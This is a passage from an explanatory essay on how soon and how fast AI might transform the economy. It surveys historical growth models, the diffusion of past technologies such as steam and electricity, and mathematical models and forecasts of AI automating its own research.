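| Output since 10,000 BC (preferred) | 2047 |
| The same, with the oldest figures cut by almost two-thirds | 2050 |
| The same, with the oldest figures almost tripled | 2043 |
| Output since 1 million BC, figures for each decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| Output since 1 million BC, figures for each year after 1950 | 2060 |
| Population since 10,000 BC | 2175 |

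Roodman does not expect infinite output, because inventions take time to spread, people change their behaviour, and growth uses up natural resources. When he adds resource depletion to his model, simulated output shoots up and then collapses. He takes the model's infinities as a sign that the economy is less stable than it looks, and could either take off, most plausibly because of AI, or crash.

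The curve also implies much faster growth in recent years than the world economy has had. Without the shocks, a curve that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of 6.5% in 2019, almost 9% in 2026 and 30% in about 2041.

### How far to trust the figures

World population figures for dates such as 5000 BC are estimates, because nobody took a count at the time. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who made the most widely used estimates, acknowledged that they occasionally guessed. Roodman uses error margins of 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

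Other historians' estimates are a weak check on these numbers because many of them come from the same sources. Angus Maddison, whose figures for world output are the standard ones, drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500 (What We Owe the Future, *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, 2023). Bradford De Long, the economic historian whose output series Hanson used, warns in a paper on the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's website that agreement between authorities does not make their estimates correct.

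For ancient times, the output figures add little to the population figures. Roodman calculates his starting value by multiplying 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year. From that starting point to 1500, he fills gaps in the income figures by assuming that income rose along with population.

Still, errors of this size are too small to account for the acceleration. If 8 million people were alive in 10,000 BC instead of 4 million, average population growth up to AD 1 falls from 0.037% a year to 0.031%, and both rates are tiny by modern standards. The data cannot establish how growth changed between then and now, including whether it sped up smoothly or in jumps.

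Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for his simpler version and 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison unfairly favors the model with jumps, because a sum of four exponentials has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three. But Roodman also finds a break when he checks his own curve. When he fits it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 is higher than in 95% of the simulated futures. Output in 1870 and 1913 is also surprisingly high, and every figure since 1990 is surprisingly low.

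A comment on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* notes that both models extrapolate from history and that neither has a better claim to be the default. If growth naturally accelerates, the steady growth of recent generations needs explaining, whereas steady growth is normal if growth comes in modes. On the second view, anyone who predicts another jump has to name a cause as powerful as farming or industry.

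### Steady growth at the frontier

The most serious evidence against the smooth curve comes from countries that already use the best technology. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, even though the economy became far larger. Poorer countries can grow faster for a while by adopting what others have invented, as Japan did and China has done since. This has raised world growth, but the effect will end when those countries catch up.

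Open Philanthropy, in a report on explosive growth, replies that 120 years of steady growth is too short a record to rule out faster growth in the future. This is a fair point, since farming economies grew slowly for thousands of years before industry. However, it shows only that another acceleration is possible, whereas in Roodman's model one is practically certain.

Holden Karnofsky argues in *The "most important century" blog post series* that steady growth cannot last indefinitely. At the present rate of 2% a year, the economy would run out of atoms in the galaxy within 10,000 years, so growth must eventually slow, speed up and hit limits sooner, or collapse. This is a good argument against extrapolating 2% growth forever, but it is easily compatible with another century of it.

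### Fewer children, and machines as researchers

Kremer's loop depends on extra output leading to extra people, which no longer happens. As the world became much richer, the average number of children per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Roodman, following the economist Oded Galor, thinks better technology made skills more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. In a fuller version of Kremer's model, population growth also eventually falls because richer people choose smaller families.

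Gilson (2022) reported for Stanford's business school that the United Nations expected the world's population to stabilise by the early 22nd century and then shrink. If ideas keep getting harder to find, steady progress requires more and more researchers, and a shrinking population will eventually fail to supply them. Hanson now expects falling population to halt innovation. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he calls the arrival of human-level AI before then an "off chance".

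AI could repair the loop by doing the research itself. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes models in which the amount of AI labour equals computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it. Doubling the efficiency is then like doubling the number of researchers, who can then improve it again. An economy can also turn extra output into chips much faster than it can raise and educate a scientist. Hanson estimated in his 2008 essay that making workers as fast as they were needed could by itself double or quadruple growth rates.

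This would restore only part of the feedback loop Kremer described. In his account, inventors improved farming and farming fed more inventors, so the loop included the whole economy. The loop in Ord's example includes only AI research, and AI could become far more efficient without houses or medicines getting much cheaper. If some essential tasks still needed people, the number of people would continue to limit growth.

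### Looking for signs in the present economy

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, took a different approach and checked whether computing had begun to speed up the rest of the US economy. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2012, but overall economic growth did not rise sharply. He explains this in terms of how easily information can replace other things.

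Suppose a family spends $10 a week on information and $90 on everything else, and the price of information halves. If the family now buys three times as much information, it spends $15 on it, and the fast-improving sector becomes a larger share of the economy. If it buys only one and a half times as much, it spends $7.50, and further improvements matter less and less. Economists call the first case elastic substitution and the second inelastic. Overall growth rises towards the growth rate of the information sector in the first case and falls towards that of the slowest sectors in the second.

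Nordhaus applies the same reasoning to production. If firms can easily replace labour and materials with computers and software, a growing share of their inputs will be equipment that improves very fast. He therefore tests whether spending is shifting towards fast-improving products and whether inputs are shifting towards information capital. He concludes that the singularity is "not near".

The labour share is worth watching for the same reason. A singularity on the production side would require it to fall. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected such a fall if AI progress is rapid, but they did not expect explosive growth to come with it.

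These tests would probably give little warning of a sudden change, because they measure how well past machines replaced people. In a 2008 essay, Hanson compares machine abilities to a rising sea and human tasks to the land. The water may climb a steep shore for decades and then, with one more small rise, flood a wide plateau. If many jobs need about the same level of ability, replacing people with machines could go quickly from difficult to easy.

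### Onset and duration

The historical record is compatible with an onset 50 to 100 years from now, and with almost any other date. Hanson's methods put the next growth mode anywhere from the 1960s to 2162. Roodman's preferred curve reaches 30% growth in about 2041, while his fit to population reaches infinity in 2175. All these dates assume that growth still responds to size as it did in the past. If AI is what restores that response, the date depends on when AI can do the work, which can't be estimated from output figures from the Middle Ages. The record is better evidence against assuming that 2% or 3% growth is permanent than it is for any particular date.

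Both methods imply a short duration. Hanson notes that the switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries, in each case less time than the old economy needed to double. By that rule, the next switch would take less than 15 years. If it were as gradual as the industrial revolution, relative to the growth rates involved, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign. On Roodman's curve, growth would rise from 10% a year to infinity in about 18 years.

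The growth record supports a long wait before the change begins more than it supports a change that then takes 50 to 100 years. But the case for a quick change assumes that transitions shorten in step with doubling times, an assumption based on only two examples. It also measures the transition by world output, which could multiply through automated factories in a few countries while most people elsewhere lived much as before.

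## How long earlier technologies took to change society

The histories of individual technologies are a better guide than world output to how long a transformation lasts. Historians can date an invention, its first profitable use and the time when most people came to depend on it. For the most important inventions, the whole process usually took many decades. These histories are the strongest evidence that the changes AI brings will take 50 years or more once they have begun.

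### Steam engines

Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, argues in Roots of Progress' *big tech transitions are slow* (2024) that someone who saw it could have correctly predicted that engines would one day power everything and make horses obsolete, but that farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Factories took more than fifty years to adopt steam engines widely, and steamships and locomotives took about a hundred years to appear.

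The engines' limitations caused much of this delay. Newcomen's machine moved back and forth, which suited a pump but not a mill, so the best way to run a factory with one was to pump water upstream to feed a water wheel. It also burned so much fuel that it paid only where coal was cheap. James Watt's engines turned a wheel smoothly and used much less coal, but they were too heavy to move themselves, and locomotives became possible only with high-pressure steam. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, where heavy machines damage the soil. Tractors spread rapidly in the early twentieth century, with the internal combustion engine.

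At first, steam increased the demand for horses. Railways carried goods over long distances, but horses still had to haul them from the station to the farm or house. An agricultural census of 1860 reported an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses". Rising demand therefore did not mean that horses were safe from replacement.

Two hundred years overestimates how long the change took, because the few pumps in coal mines at the start did not change society. Watt's first commercial engines went to work in 1776, and by the 1851 census, 75 years later, most people in Britain lived in towns. The world as a whole reached that point in about 2007, by the United Nations' estimate. Town life is only a rough measure of living in an industrial society, but the gap between Britain and the world is so large that any estimate of duration has to specify which people it covers.

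### Electric motors

Electric motors are a better example of delay caused by people and organisations, because they worked well long before factories got much out of them. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the century, and didn't reach about half until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity then rose quickly during the 1920s.

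David was answering the economist Robert Solow's quip that you could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. As the technology publisher O'Reilly retells David's history, factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one giant electric motor. The motor turned the same long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Machines still had to stand along the shaft, so the work changed little.

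The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. The old shafts and belts had taken up as much as 40% of the factory floor, according to the World Economic Forum's *Businesses weren't ready for electricity or digitalization* (2017). Without them, factories had room for windows. Owners could also build near ports and cities, since they no longer needed coal or running water on site.

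David explains that few owners did this in the 1890s because a steam-powered factory that still ran well was worth keeping, and getting the full benefit of electricity often required a new building. Young, fast-growing industries electrified first because they were building new factories anyway. The delay therefore depended partly on how long factories lasted and how long managers took to learn.

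Writers disagree about how long this delay was, mainly because they count from different events. Sarma and colleagues cite two to four decades from the first use of electricity in factories. IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* gives nearly 40 years from Edison's first power station, and Crawford gives about fifty from the invention of the motor. All three estimates end with gains in factory productivity, but daily life changed on a different schedule. About half of American homes had electricity by the mid-1920s, but roughly nine in ten farms were still without it a decade later.

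### Adoption across countries

Steam and electricity are only two cases, and writers tend to choose them because they were slow. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones. Steamships took more than a century to reach the average country, while personal computers and mobile phones took less than twenty years.

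The trend toward shorter adoption lags is probably real, but the data may exaggerate it. The data end in the early 2000s, so they could not show a fifty-year lag for a technology invented in 1980, and the average lag for that technology leaves out countries that had not yet adopted it.

Comin and Hobijn's lag also ends when a country starts to use a technology, which can be long before most of its people do. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri separated the date a technology arrives in a country from how heavily people then use it. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in arrival dates, but falling further behind in how much they use each technology. The shorter lags are therefore good evidence that AI will reach nearly every country quickly, but much weaker evidence that it will soon change how most people there live.

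### Fifty-year cycles

The economist Carlota Perez thinks technology changes society in cycles of fifty years or more. Battelle explains in *Is AI the “Big Bang” or Merely a “Turning Point”?* that each cycle has two halves. During installation, investors put large sums into the new technology and its infrastructure while established businesses resist it. During deployment, the technology becomes normal practice and its benefits spread through the whole economy. Perez's cycles began with the industrial revolution, followed by steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and cars, and then computers and the internet.

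Perez dates the beginnings of the five cycles to 1771, 1829, 1875, 1908 and 1971. The gaps between them are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years, an average of 50. Four gaps that vary this much are a poor basis for predicting the next one. The gaps also depend on which events Perez chose to mark the beginnings, such as Ford's Model T for 1908 and Intel's first microprocessor for 1971.

AI's place in these cycles is also unclear. Perez regards it as part of the internet cycle, and Battelle suggests that it may be the turning point between that cycle's two halves. But the internet cycle is already 55 years old, so if it is only halfway through, it will last about twice as long as the average. If AI instead started a new cycle in the early 2020s, and that cycle lasts fifty years, it will end in the 2070s. People will probably not know which description is right until much of the change is over.

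### What people infer about AI

Crawford guesses that the transition to an "intelligence age" will take decades. He notes that farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so he expects AI to be faster. He also thinks sustained growth above 10% a year could follow, which is far more than most economists expect. He disagrees with people who have short timelines mainly about speed.

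*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most detailed argument of this kind. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the title does not mean that AI will matter little. Their median prediction is that transformative economic and social effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades", but they give no probabilities.

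Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of AI into four stages. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates them with law firms. Training a better language model is invention, and building a legal research tool with it is innovation. Adoption is a firm's decision to use the tool. Diffusion is the slower process in which many firms take it up and change their procedures, and perhaps the law, to suit it. Each stage has its own speed limit, and developers often need to see how people use one version before they can improve it. A sudden improvement in models therefore speeds up only the first stage directly.

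Narayanan has since narrowed the conditions under which he defends this view. In September 2025, he and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology. In July 2026, he said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the argument holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. This concession is limited, because he added that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

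In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards AI self-improvement. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the transformation more than the speed of AI progress does.

Hanson relies on economists' work on general-purpose technologies, inventions like steam and computers that many industries can use. Businesses had to reorganise and buy complementary equipment before they got the full benefit of these technologies. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, published on Overcoming Bias, he predicts that AI will take decades to have a big economic impact, such as a noticeable effect on national growth or on the share of people in work. This prediction is compatible with his estimate that the next jump in growth would take less than 15 years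 if present AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology and the machines that could cause such a jump come later.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that research ideas take ten to twenty years to become solid demonstrations. Software typically takes another 20 years or more to scale up, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the world's economy, he says, takes over 50 years of large-scale use. His software example is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Linux, a free version, followed in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012.

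Brooks says sailing ships, domestic electricity, air travel and container shipping each took more than 50 years to reshape the economy, but he gives no start or end dates, so his figure is hard to check. When a reader suggested that the cycles might be getting shorter, perhaps ten years now, Brooks replied that there was no reason to assume this time is different. Comin and Hobijn's data do give a reason to expect somewhat shorter cycles, but they are far from enough to establish a figure of ten years.

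*When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, is closest to the 50-to-100-year view. Lambert says the world is in the "first half decade" of a diffusion process that will last 50 years and could take a century. He thinks the average American's daily life, including home, appliances and vehicles, will very likely look much the same in 50 years. He also expects AI to become as fundamental as electricity for knowledge work, perhaps within 18 months, and he estimates that knowledge work makes up half of the American economy. These predictions seem hard to reconcile, because such a large change in half the economy would probably change the daily lives of the people who work in it.

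Crawford, Hanson, and Narayanan and Kapoor all forecast "decades", but that could mean 20 years or 80, so they agree less than they seem to. They also draw on largely the same cases, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

### Tools and replacements

The main objection is that these delays arose because people had to learn to use a tool and reorganise their work around it. AI might make that unnecessary by replacing the worker. A translator may need years to get the most out of new software, but a publisher who is satisfied with machine translation can stop hiring translators immediately. The same could happen to whole firms. A new company that used AI for nearly all its work would have no old habits to change and could take customers from established companies.

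In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman adds that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas people had to redesign jobs to suit earlier technologies. Adventurous companies or lightly regulated countries could then out-compete cautious ones, much as Uber did by ignoring taxi laws. Williams's *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) describes a stronger view among people who expect superintelligence soon. They think it would transform the world very soon after arriving, even though electricity and the internet took decades.

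Narayanan and Kapoor's guide defending the slow view includes a small example of AI removing an obstacle to its own use. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. GPT-5 then began choosing for the user, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically. A change to the product had removed much of a delay that had looked like human habit. However, choosing a model from a menu is much easier to automate than running a hospital.

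Software engineering is a harder test, since AI is good at it and few laws restrict its use there. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published in AI as Normal Technology in June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the work into three stages: deciding what to build, writing the code, and checking it and taking responsibility for it. AI has automated most of the second stage, but a study of 100,000 developers found that an eightfold increase in code led to only 30% more software releases. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first and third stages will resist automation however capable AI becomes, because companies will still need people to set goals and answer for mistakes.

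This is good evidence that automating most of a job can leave plenty of work for people. It is weaker evidence about AI that could also do the deciding and checking, because engineers still did both. According to the same essay, automation has eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, the elevator operator. But an occupation can survive the loss of most of its jobs, as farming has.

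Radiology raises the same difficulty. Prospect, a British magazine, reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, primarily in radiology, yet employs 55% more radiologists than when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Hinton was wrong about the timing, but radiologist numbers may be growing alongside AI as horse numbers grew alongside the railways, in which case we can infer little from that growth about demand for radiologists once a machine can do the whole job.

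### Obstacles that replacement would not remove

Even a perfect replacement may need legal permission. AI could discover a drug in a week, but the drug would still need years of clinical trials. Some places also ban AI from giving legal advice. Kapoor and colleagues think many of these rules should be reformed, and a government that wanted faster change could shorten some of the delays. However, reform can be slow even when its benefits are obvious. American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous costs of not modernising it.

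Liability could slow or speed up the replacement of people by AI. If an AI-run clinic harmed a patient, the patient could still sue its owners, who might therefore pay doctors to check the AI's decisions. But if AI made fewer mistakes than doctors, insurers might eventually charge more to cover clinics that relied on people. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability alone does not remove liability, but it could make relying on doctors the riskier choice for owners. This may take time, as with self-driving cars, which Kapoor and colleagues describe as safer than human drivers but still facing resistance.

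A customer also needs evidence that a replacement works. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms, according to a passage by Narayanan and Kapoor quoted in Second Thoughts. A computer can check some kinds of code in seconds, so AI can quickly build up a good record there. Finding out whether a treatment prevents heart attacks ten years later takes ten years, however intelligent the AI is.

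Physical equipment adds another delay. In 1987, Brooks first saw a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway. He rode in a forerunner of Waymo's robotaxis in 2012, and Waymo now has a licence to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. A robotaxi is a true replacement, because it removes the driver and the passenger has almost nothing to learn, but getting this far still took almost 40 years.

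Much of that time went into making the cars drive well enough, as with the early steam engines, so it is mostly a delay before the change begins. Better AI could shorten delays of this kind in other industries. Replacing the vehicles would still take time. The average car on American roads is more than twelve years old, so even if every new car drove itself starting tomorrow, people would be driving many of the old ones well into the 2040s. Houses and power stations last even longer than cars.

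The replacement argument is therefore most convincing for work that people do on computers, where customers can check the results quickly and the law requires no licence. Changes that depend on medicine, buildings or transport would probably take much longer, even with the same AI.

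## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

AI researchers work mostly on computers and can often test an idea within days, so theirs is one of the jobs AI could take over early. Better AI would then speed up the research that produces better AI. No earlier technology did much of the work of inventing its own successor, which makes this feedback the strongest reason to expect a short transition. I. J. Good made the argument in words in 1965. Economists and AI researchers have since turned it into equations, which make it easier to see what it depends on.

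### The basic equation

Most of these models start from

dA/dt = k·A^r

where A is the capability of AI, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and k is a constant. The exponent r measures how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, so growth is hyperbolic and A reaches infinity at a finite date. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

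| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Capability after four years (start = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 19 |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 50 |
| 1 | the same | 256 |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | infinite after 46 months |
| 2 | half as long | infinite after 12 months |

A small change in r can therefore determine whether there is a singularity. But an r below 1 doesn't have to mean slow progress, since a fiftyfold improvement in four years would still be fast.

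### Where r comes from

The usual way to derive r begins with a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Economists call it semi-endogenous, because growth comes from research within the economy but lasts only as long as the amount of research keeps rising. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is how productive each one is. λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the rate of discovery. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

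With a fixed number of human researchers, progress in this model slows down in percentage terms. AI changes this. If it does all the research, L equals C·A, where C is the amount of computing power and A is now the efficiency with which AI uses it. Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation and gets

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

So r is 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 when λ is larger than β, that is, when the benefit of extra AI researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the research. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.1.

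This equation describes a growing number of AI workers of the same ability. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as a rough lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### Estimates of r

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made the best-known estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Confusingly, they use r for λ divided by β, but their r also passes 1 exactly when λ equals β. Their central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. After allowing for limits on how efficient software can become, they gave about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

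The range is wide because nobody has good data on the inputs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain that under steady growth λ/β equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a new method needs less computing power, or compute, to reach the same capability. They collect estimates of its annual growth, which range from a factor of 1.5 for small models to a factor of 10 for all parts of AI development together. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown by a factor of two to three a year, and the total stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3.

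Suppose research effort has tripled each year. Then λ/β is 1 if efficiency also tripled, 2.1 if it rose tenfold, and less than 0.4 if it rose 1.5 times. Published measurements are therefore compatible with either a singularity or a fizzle. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute the companies use to run AI as a researcher.

They also roughly estimated whether today's feedback, with people still doing much of the research, is strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more staff or compute. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. To sustain an acceleration, each extra point would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15%. Since AI companies began using coding agents, the increase has been around 9% per point.

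This result is evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by September 2026, when the paper appeared. However, the 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and Cunningham and colleagues say it has been rising. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, so the 9% may already be out of date.

### How long each round takes

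The basic equation treats AI as improving continuously. In practice, an AI system has to design a change, and a new model has to be trained with it, before that model can begin the next round. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

If the first round of improvement takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into two years, because 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... adds up to 24 months. Capability would become infinite by the end of those two years if each round added even a fixed amount.

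Suppose that no round can take less than a month, perhaps because training and testing a model takes that long. The first four rounds go as before and finish after 22.5 months. After that, each round takes a month, so the model no longer has a singularity.

| Months from the start | Rounds finished, no minimum | Rounds finished, one-month minimum | Capability with the minimum, if each round doubles it | Capability with the minimum, if each round adds 10% |
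| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 21 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 1.3 |
| 24 | infinitely many | 5 | 32 | 1.6 |
| 36 | – | 17 | 131,072 | 5.1 |

With a minimum of three months per round, AI would finish only eight rounds of improvement in the first three years. If its capability doubled each round, it would grow 256-fold.

Ord proves that a singularity requires the rounds of improvement to take a finite total time and the improvements to add up to infinity. Rounds can keep getting shorter without meeting the first condition. If they took 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and so on (12 divided by the number of the round), their total length would grow without limit and there would be no singularity. Even a huge improvement in each round cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

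Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a particular date. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, its capability would always stay finite, though many people would take such growth as a sign of an approaching singularity. Kurzweil preferred an equation of this kind, with dA/dt proportional to A·log(A), because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

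The length of a round of improvement depends on what is being improved. An AI agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, although the gains probably run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. Improving the methods for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord thinks it plausible that AI would shorten the rounds to some minimum length, after which progress would continue at a much faster but steady percentage rate until capability finally leveled off.

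The absence of a true singularity might make little difference to people living through the transformation. Ord points out that if AI made research just ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress. He also warns that short-term measurements cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, because the feedback might strengthen or weaken later. That limits what anyone can conclude from the 9% estimate.

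### The AI Futures Model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates dates for the process. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, enters forecasts of the leading AI company's compute and human workforce and estimates of how AI's skills improve. It then runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain numbers.

In the first stage, AI becomes an automated coder, able to do all the company's programming. In the second, it acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. This stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and the company no longer needs human researchers. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it is superintelligent. The group defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually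 all cognitive tasks.

Better programming matters less and less after the first stage, because the company can write more experiments than it has the compute to run. The speed of the later stages depends largely on research taste, which makes each experiment more valuable. Under Lifland's median assumptions, if only taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last, so the feedback weakens. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get shorter instead.

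Lifland's version of the model gives a 26% chance that AI will go from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance that it will do so in under three. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out how AI would help design and make hardware and contribute to the rest of the economy.

The starting date depends heavily on some assumptions that are hard to check. The original model extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, to a level that seemed sufficient for an automated coder. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the assumption about whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

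The group has also made large corrections to its models. Its December 2025 model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. About two years of that difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The group hadn't noticed that the older model assumed software progress never gets harder.

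### The revisions of 2026

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues used new data to shorten their estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his guess of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Lifland's median forecast for when an automated coder would arrive moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

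Later in the year, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In a simple version, Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

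The evidence on how much AI currently speeds up work is poor. Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of 4 times in an April 2026 survey. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but this is probably an underestimate because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true figure were 1.04, Kokotajlo's calculation would give about 45 months instead of 21. As long as growth stays exponential, the result depends surprisingly little on the starting speed-up.

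All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before settling his own numbers.

The most important revision for the length of the transition was to make the company train a model with a discovery before that discovery could improve its AI. Earlier versions let the discovery improve the AI at once. The added training time corresponds to Ord's generation time, and it made the step to superintelligence somewhat slower. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, worried about further delays that nobody had thought of, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a six-month minimum for the step from automated coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually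 all cognitive tasks. The group also now says explicitly that its forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI down.

### What could hold back the feedback

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, starts from the trends that any explosion would build on. It multiplies three yearly improvements: 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, 2.5 times as much spending on hardware, and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient. Together, they make "effective compute" grow about 10-fold a year, or 10-billion-fold in a decade.

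Spending is the least sustainable of the three, since growth of 2.5 times a year would make it nearly 10,000 times larger after ten years. Genewein and colleagues therefore also consider what would happen if spending stopped growing. The cost of work AI can already do would still fall by at least three-quarters every year, even if AI never became more capable. Work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

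Cheap compute might not bring much more capability, however. If each equal step in capability needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, exponential growth in compute gives only linear progress. More capable models may also cost far more to run. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow growth into an S-shaped curve long before any singularity, but say nobody knows when these frictions will start to matter.

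#### Experiments

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a larger number of researchers would have to share it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for the final training of its models and most of the rest for experiments.

METR's simpler model has eight adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and research in it depends on both labour and compute. METR assumes that labour accounts for between 12% and 35% of their combined effect. At the middle of METR's ranges, λ for labour alone is about 0.2 and β is about 0.65. A hundredfold increase in research labour would then make research go only about two and a half times as fast. If AI did all the research, r would be only about 0.55, so software could not produce an explosion by itself.

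The model still gives a median date of 2032 for AI to automate 99% of AI research, because it assumes that compute keeps growing quickly until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. Most of its simulations also make AI software at least a thousand times more efficient by 2035. An early onset therefore depends on companies continuing to buy and build much more computing power, and doesn't require r to be above 1. Governments can observe and control growth in computing power more easily than improvements in software.

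#### Parts that AI cannot improve

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of model-building than with others, which could cause short "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI reduces the compute for one of them to almost zero. Training still needs about half as much compute as before, so efficiency roughly doubles, and improving the first process further would bring almost no further gain. Similarly, if software already achieves 50% of a chip's theoretical maximum performance, AI can at most double that performance by improving the software.

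People could be the limiting factor if AI lacked research taste. At the opposite extreme, AI could become excellent at optimising AI software while improving little at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. It would be most likely in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding, and most of the economy could keep growing much as before.

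#### Data and hardware

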